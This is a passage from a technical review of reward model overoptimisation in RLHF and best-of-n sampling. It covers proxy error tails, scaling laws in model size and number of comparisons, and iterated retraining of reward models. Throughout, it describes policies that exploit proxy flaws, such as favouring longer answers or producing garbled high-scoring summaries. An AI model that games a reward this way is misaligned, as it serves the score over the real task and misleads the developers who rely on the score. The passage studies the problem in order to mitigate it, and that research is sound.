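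For example, suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. One in a trillion of the reference policy's answers then scores above 10,000. A policy that produces such answers once in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises the average score by at least 10 with a divergence of about 0.02 nats. If scores exceeded t with probability e^(−t), raising the average by 10 in this way would take about 10 nats. If the new policy produces even higher-scoring answers but less often, the divergence needed for the same gain approaches zero in the first case but not in the second.

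The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true reward could rise.

They also proved that if the error is independent of the true reward, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its score. Because the score is the sum of the true reward and the error, this exponential splits into one factor for each. The two are independent, so the error's factor increases the divergence but doesn't make the policy favour worse answers.

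Whether the proxy's error is independent of true quality matters as much as the error's tail. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true quality is Gaussian, and the proxy score equals it except for answers within one standard deviation of average, where the proxy has Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but almost all of the very highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting for those scores brings true quality back down to average.

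Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out where best-of-n ends up as n grows, for true rewards with a maximum and a minimum:

| Error added to the true reward | True reward as n grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, independent | Rises to the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Levels off between the average and the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Returns to the average of a random draw |
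| Gaussian, with the widest spread at one level of quality | Moves to that level, which may be below average |

An extreme score needs a large error, a very good answer, or both. Under Gaussian error, a slightly larger error is far less likely, so better answers dominate the top scores because they need less error to get there. Under heavy-tailed error, an error of 101 is almost as likely as one of 100, so an extra point of true quality barely improves an answer's chance of an extreme score.

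In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 samples, true reward always fell with the four heaviest-tailed error distributions. A higher correlation between the proxy and true reward only made the fall later and smaller. When they gave the worst answers the widest Gaussian errors, true reward fell in four of six settings, by as much as 1.9 standard deviations. In one of those four, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

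### How many times can the curve turn?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied families of policies in which one setting, such as n in best-of-n, steadily shifts probability toward higher proxy scores. They conclude that true reward along such a family has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

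They state this for any true reward with upper and lower limits, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 99th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for the rest. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of 0.49 at n = 1, 0.93 at n = 6, 0.06 at n = 500 and nearly 1 at n = 100,000, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

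Gui and colleagues proved a version for best-of-n that avoids this problem. The best-of-n curve has no more turning points than a plot of answers' average true reward against their proxy rank, from lowest to highest. Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for best-of-n if average true reward has at most one turning point as proxy rank rises. If it rises and then falls, a developer can safely stop adding samples once quality starts to fall, because quality won't recover. If it falls and then rises, quality may drop at first and recover with more samples.

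Best-of-n with n samples depends mainly on the top 1/n of the reward model's ranking. At n = 64, nearly half the chosen answers come from the top 1%. Ranking errors within that 1% have little effect on accuracy over ordinary pairs, but they can determine how good the chosen answers are. A flaw confined to the top 0.01% has almost no effect until n reaches the thousands, so quality that rises up to n = 100 may still fall by n = 10,000.

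### When wrong answers have the longer tail

For problems with a checkable answer, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. The first extra sample helps if a random correct answer usually outscores a random incorrect one. With very many samples, only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter. This gives four phases, with the same shapes that Khalaf and colleagues list:

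| | Correct answers dominate the highest scores | Incorrect answers dominate the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one | Keeps improving | Improves, then falls |
| An incorrect answer usually outscores a correct one | Falls, then improves | Falls from the start |

If both score distributions are Gaussian, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean, μ_c > μ_w, and incorrect answers have the larger spread, σ_w > σ_c. The best of n draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so the wider distribution eventually overtakes. Setting the two maxima equal gives the number of samples at which this happens:

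n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

This gives only a rough estimate of where quality peaks. With means one point apart and σ_c = 1, the estimate is about 270,000 samples if σ_w = 1.2 but only about 260 if σ_w = 1.3, so a modest error in estimating the spreads can change it about a thousandfold.

An imperfect proxy slows improvement even while quality is still rising. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with n, but Yano and colleagues found that with Gaussian scores it shrinks only as a power of n.

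The theory was tested on mathematics and programming problems, using 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, 10,000 answers per pair, and six reward models. Correct answers had a higher average score, but incorrect answers often had a larger spread of scores, the combination that makes quality rise and then fall. Some of the measured best-of-n curves did bend down.

### Two proxies and five answers

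Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A policy has five possible answers, and two proxies score them:

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
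| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare answers, d and e. Proxy B is almost exactly right about everything except a, the most common answer, which is worthless and gets its highest score. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.31. Best-of-n changes it as follows:

| n | Proxy A's score | True reward under A | Proxy B's score | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
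| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under proxy A, the first few samples mostly replace a with b or c, which are real improvements. By n = 64, the sample usually contains d or e, and the proxy picks one of them. The best policy under a KL penalty behaves similarly. As Wahi weakened the penalty, the policy's true reward rose to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40.

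Under proxy B, every additional sample lowers quality. The whole decline happens within 0.69 nats, the divergence of a policy that always answers a, so even a very tight limit on divergence gives little protection against an error on a common answer.

An accuracy test would reveal the flaw in B but not the one in A. On pairs of different answers drawn from the reference policy, A picks the better answer 94% of the time and B only 21%. Reward models in use are more accurate than guessing on average, so quality across all prompts is unlikely to decline from the start, though it can on particular prompts.

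### Which explanation fits the measurements?

The measured rise doesn't favour either account of it. The small-change argument and the information bound both predict a straight line in d.

Independent Gaussian error alone can't explain the measured fall in gold reward, because gold reward would never decline under it. It would also keep the wasted share of the proxy's gain constant throughout training. In the run from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* where gold reward levelled off, this share kept growing, so the proxy was becoming less reliable.

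The direct evidence is against heavy tails, but it does not rule them out. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly Gaussian, although its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge by more than 13 nats but raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. They conclude that the fall Gao and colleagues measured probably came from errors that depend on an answer's quality, but add that a better search might still find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them even though the open ones did not.

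How far quality falls may also indicate why it falls. Independent heavy-tailed error can lower best-of-n only to the quality of a random draw. The garbled summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimised policy look worse than an ordinary draw from its reference policy, which suggests that the reward model overrated bad answers in particular.

The curves can't show why the reward model overrates some answers. It may be extrapolating a rule such as "longer is better" beyond its training data, or its errors may vary more on bad answers. Gui and colleagues showed that a best-of-n curve depends only on the average true reward at each proxy rank, so two causes that produce the same averages produce the same curve. To tell the causes apart, researchers have to read the highest-scoring answers, or collect new labels for them and check whether the errors go away.

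A fall may also be less common at modest n than these theories suggest. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on 32 answers per prompt, from four language models, across five kinds of task with checkable answers. Falls were rare, and all were in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a clear fall when given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answer, its best n dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy had fallen by 6 percentage points by n = 256.

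Most of this theory describes selection from a fixed set of answers. None of it derives the logarithm in the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to often produce answers that the reference policy would almost never produce.

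## How far can a policy move, given the reward model's size and data?

A policy can move further before true quality peaks if its reward model is larger or has learned from more comparisons. Gao and colleagues found smooth trends for size but no clean law for data. A theory from September 2026 proposes that the divergence budget should grow only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Its predicted gains fit experiments with a gold reward model well, but those experiments largely did not test the budget itself.

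### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues held the data and the policy fixed and varied the proxy's size. In their formula for gold reward under best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, so a tenfold increase in parameters shifted each coefficient by about the same amount every time. In their formula for reinforcement learning, β fell roughly logarithmically as the proxy grew, while one value of α fitted every proxy.

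In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold reward at a divergence of one nat. A constant α therefore means that large and small reward models are about equally useful at first and the larger one's advantage appears later. The peak lies at a distance of e^(α/β − 1), so even a modest fall in β moves it much farther out. The table uses α = 0.4, as in the earlier invented example, and lowers β in equal steps, as would happen if the proxy's size were repeatedly multiplied by the same factor.

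| β | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at 28 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 7 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 0.175 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0.150 | 28 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.125 | 81 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| 0.100 | 403 | 2.01 | 1.23 |

A developer who finds that 28 nats is best for one reward model can lose a third of the available gain (0.35 instead of 0.54) by keeping that limit for a smaller one, but only a tenth by keeping it for a somewhat larger one. The last row also shows why the trend can't continue indefinitely. If β kept falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, it would reach zero at some finite size, and the formula would then have no peak.

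The distance at which best-of-n peaks is less sensitive to β, because it equals α/(2β). Cutting β by a quarter while α stays the same moves the peak a third further out. In the earlier best-of-n example, this raises the optimal divergence from 6.25 to 11.1 nats and the optimal n from about 1,400 to about 180,000. With a good reward model, the compute needed for sampling may stop a developer long before quality peaks.

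Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found similar patterns with openly available models. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They found that policies moved more slowly when trained against the largest proxy, so they trained those policies for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000. Policies trained for the same number of steps against different reward models can therefore end up at different distances from where they started.

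Results with much larger reward models are similar. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes training the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. A version of GPT-4 judged the results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of chat prompts. The policy trained against the largest reward model scored best after a correction for style. The smallest reward model tended to reward longer and longer answers.

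Training against the 7-billion-parameter reward model also collapsed early. In one configuration, the best checkpoint before the collapse came at step 350. Changing how the loss was averaged moved it to step 550, and limiting extreme rewards then moved it to step 950. This second change raised the ordinary ArenaHard score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the style-corrected score from 46.6 to 45.8, so some of the later improvement was probably only in style. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained stably for 600 steps without any KL penalty and scored slightly higher than with all the safeguards. These results fit the idea that a larger reward model tolerates more optimisation, though they don't show the KL divergence, in nats, at which performance peaks.

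The extra room doesn't always bring a large improvement. Hou and colleagues found that larger reward models gave only modest gains in policy training.

### Larger policies

To test whether a more capable policy exploits a reward model's flaws sooner, Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, then repeated the test with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation.

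The larger policy didn't learn to exploit the proxy in fewer steps either. After the same number of reinforcement learning steps, it had moved less from its reference policy than the smaller policy had.

Gao and colleagues offer a possible explanation that treats RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward model as the source of evidence. A larger policy is a better prior because it imitates human demonstrations better, but the evidence stays the same. On this view, the optimal budget depends mainly on the reward model, and a developer could estimate the budget on a small policy before training a large one.

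Two policy sizes are too few to establish such a rule, and both policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Later work by Hou and colleagues supports the first half of the result, as it also found that larger policies benefit less from RLHF when the reward model stays the same.

### No clean law for data

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β changed less regularly with data than with reward model size. A developer could expect more data to let the policy move further before gold reward peaked, but couldn't calculate how much further.

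"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" examines whether two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how much of that loss is due to size or data. If so, measuring the loss would be enough to predict how well a reward model holds up. The paper compares loss with gold reward under best-of-n sampling at n = 1,000, across many combinations of size and data, and finds what it calls weak evidence for the idea.

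Coste and colleagues' results count against applying a scaling law based on size and data to a single reward model. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on identical data, changing only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. The losses differed slightly. Optimising against the reward model with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while optimising against some with lower losses did. Such a law can at best describe an average over runs like these.

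### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias took up the missing question in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asking how the divergence budget should depend on the amount of preference data. Their answer is that with M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The budget K, which limits how far the policy can move, should grow in step with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The budget limits the gain until K reaches log M, so more comparisons don't help before that point. Beyond it, the data limits the gain, and moving the policy further doesn't help.

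Their model starts with a large pool of possible answers. Each answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each answer has probability p of being admissible, meaning that it is a candidate reply, regardless of its reward.

The parameter p describes how much prompts overlap in the answers that suit them. If p is 1, every answer suits every prompt, so a comparison made for one prompt is useful for all of them. If p is 0.001, hardly any of the compared answers suit another prompt. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a simplified measure of how well preference data generalises.

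The dataset consists of M pairs of answers, each with a label for the winner. Whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor which prompt will come later. The reference policy picks among admissible answers without regard to reward. The optimised policy can use the labels in any way it likes, provided its average divergence is at most K. Its gain over the reference policy then satisfies

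gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K is the σ√(2K) limit proved earlier. The part with M has a separate proof, which bounds how good the best answer in the dataset can be:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one outside the dataset yields an average reward of μ, and no gain.
2. The gain is therefore at most the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of (reward − μ) among the admissible answers in the dataset, or zero if none is above average. Even a policy that knew every reward in the dataset couldn't do better.
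3. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(reward − μ)) over those answers. There are at most 2M candidates, each is admissible with probability p, and each term averages e^(t²σ²/2). So the average of e^(tZ) is at most 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2), which is no more than (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).
4. By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of the average of e^(tZ). Dividing by t shows that the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.
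5. The best choice is t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, which makes the two terms equal and gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The proof uses the number of answers in the dataset but not the content of the labels, so the same limit holds whether the labels are noisy or reveal the exact rewards of both answers. The limit grows slowly because doubling the number of draws from a Gaussian distribution barely raises the expected maximum.

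### Nearly reaching the limit

Aouad and colleagues show that the limit isn't far too loose by constructing a dataset and a policy that come close to it. They fix a set of about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, so 300,000 comparisons cover 774 answers. If the labels are noise-free, they give the complete ranking of those answers.

The reference policy in the construction chooses uniformly among the admissible answers in this set. The optimised policy draws a random group of up to e^K of them and returns the highest-ranked. Choosing the best of s equally likely answers costs at most log s nats, so the policy stays within budget. Its gain is the expected maximum of s Gaussian draws, which for large s is close to σ√(2 log s). The group can't be larger than the number of admissible answers, about p√(2M), so for large budgets and datasets the gain approaches

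σ√(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M))))

The square root inside the logarithm halves the effect of M, because log √M is half of log M. When data is the constraint, the construction therefore gains about 1/√2, or 71%, of the upper limit. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the upper limit allows a budget of up to 13.3 nats, but the construction gains nothing beyond 6.7, the logarithm of 774.

The construction assumes that the reference policy gives only answers from the ranked set. A language model writes new text each time, so almost none of its answers will have appeared in any comparison. Since the rewards in the theory are independent, the labels would carry no information about those answers, and the gain would be zero. A real reward model learns something about new answers because they share features with old ones. The theory represents this only through p, so it suggests the shape of a curve for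 real reward models but doesn't derive it.

Noisy labels make the ranking uncertain. Aouad and colleagues assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and rank each answer by the share of its comparisons it wins. With 774 answers, each takes part in 773 comparisons, so the standard error of its share is at most 1.8 percentage points. As the number of answers grows, the loss from ranking mistakes shrinks toward zero, and the same law holds with a smaller constant.

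The guarantee is very loose at realistic dataset sizes. If the noise scale equals the standard deviation of the rewards, the proof's bound on the loss from mistakes is about 30,000 standard deviations at 300,000 comparisons, though the true loss must be far smaller. For datasets this small, the proof uses a policy that follows the label on a single pair, which is enough for the theorem but gives no useful forecast.

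### What more comparisons buy

If gain is proportional to √log M, increasing the dataset 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises it by only about 40%. Another 40% would take about 63 billion comparisons. The exact upper limit depends on p as well:

| Comparisons | √log M | Upper limit, p = 1 | Upper limit, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.53 | 3.77σ | 1.26σ |
| 6,000 | 2.95 | 4.33σ | 2.26σ |
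| 60,000 | 3.32 | 4.84σ | 3.10σ |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 5.16σ | 3.58σ |

When prompts overlap little, the limit nearly triples over the same range, because the first few thousand comparisons contain hardly any answers that suit a given prompt. So the 40% figure describes the function √log M and may not match the improvement a developer sees.

The divergence budget also grows slowly with data. A hundredfold increase in data adds 4.6 nats according to the upper limit and 2.3 according to the construction. In best-of-n, the divergence is close to log n − 1, so n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons under the upper limit, or to its square root under the construction. This budget is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, which uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

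### Measuring the gain with a 70-billion-parameter judge

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena conversations, about a third of them on coding, and had a 4-billion-parameter language model write 600 answers to each. They paired these answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt, then trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasingly large subsets of the data.

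They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They applied best-of-n for many values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 answers to match the best possible policy under a KL penalty, without training that policy.

A second set of runs used the two smaller proxies and drew each label at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability implied by the gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Such errors occur mostly in pairs with similar gold scores, where they matter least.

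To each set of ten results they fitted a curve of the form a + b · f(M) and compared four choices of f. The measure of fit, R², is the share of the variation between results that the curve accounts for. These are the values for tilting:

| Proxy | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
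| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels, gains fit √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² of 0.989. Best-of-n gave similar results, and R² ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across all ten settings. Gains don't grow in proportion to M or √M. The fits were looser with noisy labels, and Aouad and colleagues suggest this may be because the noise takes more data to average out.

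### Is it √log M or log M?

The choice between √log M and log M is much less certain. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, statistical tests found no difference between the two in any of the four settings, and log M fitted the noisy results slightly better. With noiseless labels, the tests favoured √log M for both larger proxies.

The two curves are nearly the same over this range. If they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. Even at 30 million comparisons, √log M predicts 1.59 times the measured rise, and log M predicts 1.74 times. Under either curve, buying more labels brings strongly diminishing returns.

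The constants a and b also make the test easier to pass. In the theory, the gain is zero when there is no data, and p controls how fast it rises. Fitting a curve with a free intercept tests only whether the results have the predicted shape, so it can't confirm the predicted 40% rise or the size of the limit.

The experiment enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Hou and colleagues found that new prompts improve a reward model more than extra answers to existing prompts, so a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts may gain less than the fitted curve implies.

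The amount of training also changed. Each update to the proxy's parameters used 600 comparisons, and the researchers made a single pass over the data, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Part of the early improvement may come from the additional updates. Gao and colleagues had ruled this out in their own setup, but Aouad and colleagues report no such check.

The rewards weren't exactly Gaussian either. On four example prompts, the gold scores had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.22 and −0.75. A short upper tail leaves fewer outstanding answers for optimisation to find. The fits were still good, which suggests that the slow growth doesn't depend on exactly Gaussian rewards.

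### Did the search go far enough to find the peaks?

With 8,192 answers per prompt, best-of-n reaches a divergence of about 8.0 nats. If gold reward was still rising at that point, the real peak is higher than the highest value recorded and occurs at a larger divergence. The appendix plots full best-of-n curves for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy at four dataset sizes, but the paper does not list the values of n at which gold reward peaked.

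Some peaks may have been beyond the range tested. Coste and colleagues went slightly further, to n = 12,500 (8.4 nats), and found it hard to observe a fall in gold reward, so they added 25% label noise to make it visible.

If the search missed peaks, it would underestimate gains most for the proxies trained on the most data, because they should peak latest. That would bend the measured curve downward and favour √log M over log M. The effect would also be stronger for the larger proxies, for which √log M fitted significantly better.

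As a rough check, the theory with p = 1 puts the upper limit on useful divergence above 8 nats after only about 1,500 comparisons. If reward models reached that limit, the search would have been too short for most of the datasets, and the recorded gains would have stopped rising early. The gains closely fit √log M up to 300,000 comparisons, which suggests that they kept rising. Either p is below about 0.5%, or the proxies, like the construction, extract less from their data than the upper limit allows.

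For the same reason, the experiment doesn't directly test the advice to let K grow with log M. Testing it would require the position of each peak, and the fits use only the height. The experiment also didn't involve human judges or a trained policy, both of which Aouad and colleagues name as next steps.

### A plateau in the theory, a fall in practice

The proxy in the theory's construction can't produce overoptimisation, because it scores each answer at its expected true reward given the dataset. If a policy chooses an answer with a score of 2, the true reward may be higher or lower, but it averages exactly 2. This holds for every policy that chooses using only the dataset and the prompt, so the average proxy reward equals the average true reward.

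Loosening the divergence budget can only raise the best achievable proxy reward, so it can't lower the true reward. Once data is the constraint, the gain levels off. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than log M risks overoptimisation, but in the construction the extra divergence is useless rather than harmful. The danger comes from reward models worse than this ideal one, including any that score unfamiliar answers with unwarranted confidence.

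Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied best-of-n with imperfect reward models and obtained a bound that allows a fall. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference policy's answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in true reward compared with a good target policy is at most about

C · log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

Here C measures how rarely the reference policy produces answers like the target's. The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as probable as it was under the reference policy. Best-of-n may therefore concentrate on the answers where the reward model is most wrong, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this can multiply the typical error by up to √n. With ε = 0.05, the second term could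 be as large as 0.5 at n = 100.

The best n, which balances the two terms, is proportional to (C · log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3). Huang and colleagues also prove that the error term's growth is real, since for any n the shortfall is about that large in some cases. In one of their experiments, on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with n and then fell.

Their theorem is stated in terms of the reward model's error rather than the number of comparisons, M, but the two can be linked. Suppose the squared error falls in proportion to 1/M, as it does in many simple estimation problems. Then, ignoring the slowly changing logarithm, the best n grows as the cube root of M, and the divergence budget grows as one third of log M. A hundredfold increase in data would then add 1.5 nats to the budget, compared with 2.3 from Aouad and colleagues' construction and 4.6 from their upper limit. If the error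 fell more slowly, as the reward-model measurements at large data sizes suggest it might, the budget would grow more slowly too.

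## How does the limit change when new comparisons are collected during training?

A policy can usually improve further before its true quality falls if developers collect comparisons on its latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues extended their formula for a single round of optimisation to several rounds, and it predicts that each round can improve quality as much as the first. In a later four-round experiment, the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and retraining the reward model often failed to restore the quality of policies that had already been optimised too far.

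### Why a reward model goes stale

A reward model is trained on answers from an earlier policy, so it has to extrapolate once optimisation leads the policy to write different kinds of answers. In the earlier length example, it kept giving longer answers higher scores after they had stopped being better. If new comparisons were collected between very long answers, people would prefer the shorter one in each pair, and a reward model retrained on those comparisons would stop rewarding extra length.

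*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tracks this decay in image generation. A frozen judge scored the generator's images during training, and the rank correlation between its scores and an outside panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over the run.

Better answers are also harder to rank, even for a reward model with up-to-date training data. Bai and colleagues collected comparisons about helpfulness from three sources of increasing quality. They then tested their final reward model, which had learned from all three:

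| Source of the answers | Comparisons collected | Accuracy on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67% |

Staleness can't explain the whole drop, because the training data included answers from every source. Part of the drop may be because the policies trained by reinforcement learning supplied the fewest comparisons. Good answers also tend to be close in quality, and telling them apart may take a more capable model. Fresh comparisons cover the right kind of answer, but the reward model probably learns less from each one than it did from an early comparison.

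### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, they trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its answers. They added these comparisons to the existing data, trained new reward models on everything, and trained new policies against those. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so they showed crowdworkers answers from several policies at once, taken from different weeks and different points in training.

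Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to ones trained without the last batch of data. But those policies also benefited from about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. To separate these effects, the researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings, for helpfulness only. One used a reward model trained on 44,000 comparisons of the initial policy's answers. The other used a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons, about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the improvement didn't depend on having more data.

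The experiment doesn't isolate the value of the reinforcement learning data, because another third of the mixture came from best-of-n. The two policies also trained on partly different prompts, since the researchers took each policy's prompts from its own set of comparisons. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved over the project, which would have given the later comparisons better labels.

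### The prediction for k rounds

Suppose a developer splits a total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. In a single round of reinforcement learning, gold reward follows d(α − β log d). A round that covers a distance of d/k therefore gains

(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

Adding up k of these gains, and writing log(d/k) as log d − log k, gives Gao and colleagues' formula:

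R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At any given total distance, splitting the run into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward. The peak moves as well. The slope of the new curve is α − β − β log d + β log k, and setting it to zero gives

d* = k · e^(α/β − 1)

R* = βd*

The best total distance is k times as long as for a single round, and the gold reward at the peak is k times as high. Divergence is the square of distance, so the optimal budget grows k²-fold. With the same invented coefficients as before, α = 0.4 and β = 0.15, the formula predicts:

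| Rounds | Distance at the peak | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at 28 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 28 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 112 | 1.59 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 21.2 | 448 | 3.18 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 52.9 | 2,803 | 7.94 | 2.62 |

A gain of almost eight standard deviations is hard to believe, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must fail well before ten rounds.

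Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay constant. For this to hold, each new reward model must be as useful for improving the current policy as the original was for improving the reference policy, even though the answers keep getting better and harder to rank.

They also assume that distances, measured as the square root of the divergence, add up across rounds. Two rounds of 28 nats each would then put the policy 112 nats from the reference policy. This matches their single-round runs, in which divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. But if successive rounds changed the policy in unrelated ways, the divergences themselves would add, for a total of about 56 nats. The gain from each round would be the same, but the developer would need a smaller divergence budget.

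The formula sets no lower limit on the length of a round. At a fixed total distance, log k grows without limit as the rounds get shorter, so under the formula constant retraining would produce an infinite gain. This happens because the single-round curve has an infinite slope at zero. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to stop holding below some minimum distance, which they did not measure.

Even under these assumptions, retraining removes only part of the error. If every round covers exactly one nat, log(d/k) is zero and the total gain is αd, so gold reward rises linearly with slope α. This slope reflects milder errors, such as independent noise in the scores. A new reward model with equally noisy scores loses the same share of each gain, even when it is trained on new data.

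### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps, with a very small KL penalty. They repeated almost every setup with eight random seeds and compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

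| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round's only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | Using all of them worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward models | The latest only, the average score, the lowest score, or a model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small proxies |
| Policy | Restart from the reference policy, continue from the last policy, or start at a point in between | Restarting was the most reliable |

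In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy's divergence reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, whichever comparisons the proxy was trained on. This included proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, so fresh data helped without an increase in quantity, as in Bai and colleagues' controlled test. Proxies trained on all the comparisons had four times as much data by the last round, which probably explains much of their lead.

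Combining reward models was more useful with 160-million-parameter proxies. Optimising the average or the lowest of their scores came close to the results from pooling all the comparisons, but it also required running every earlier reward model during policy training.

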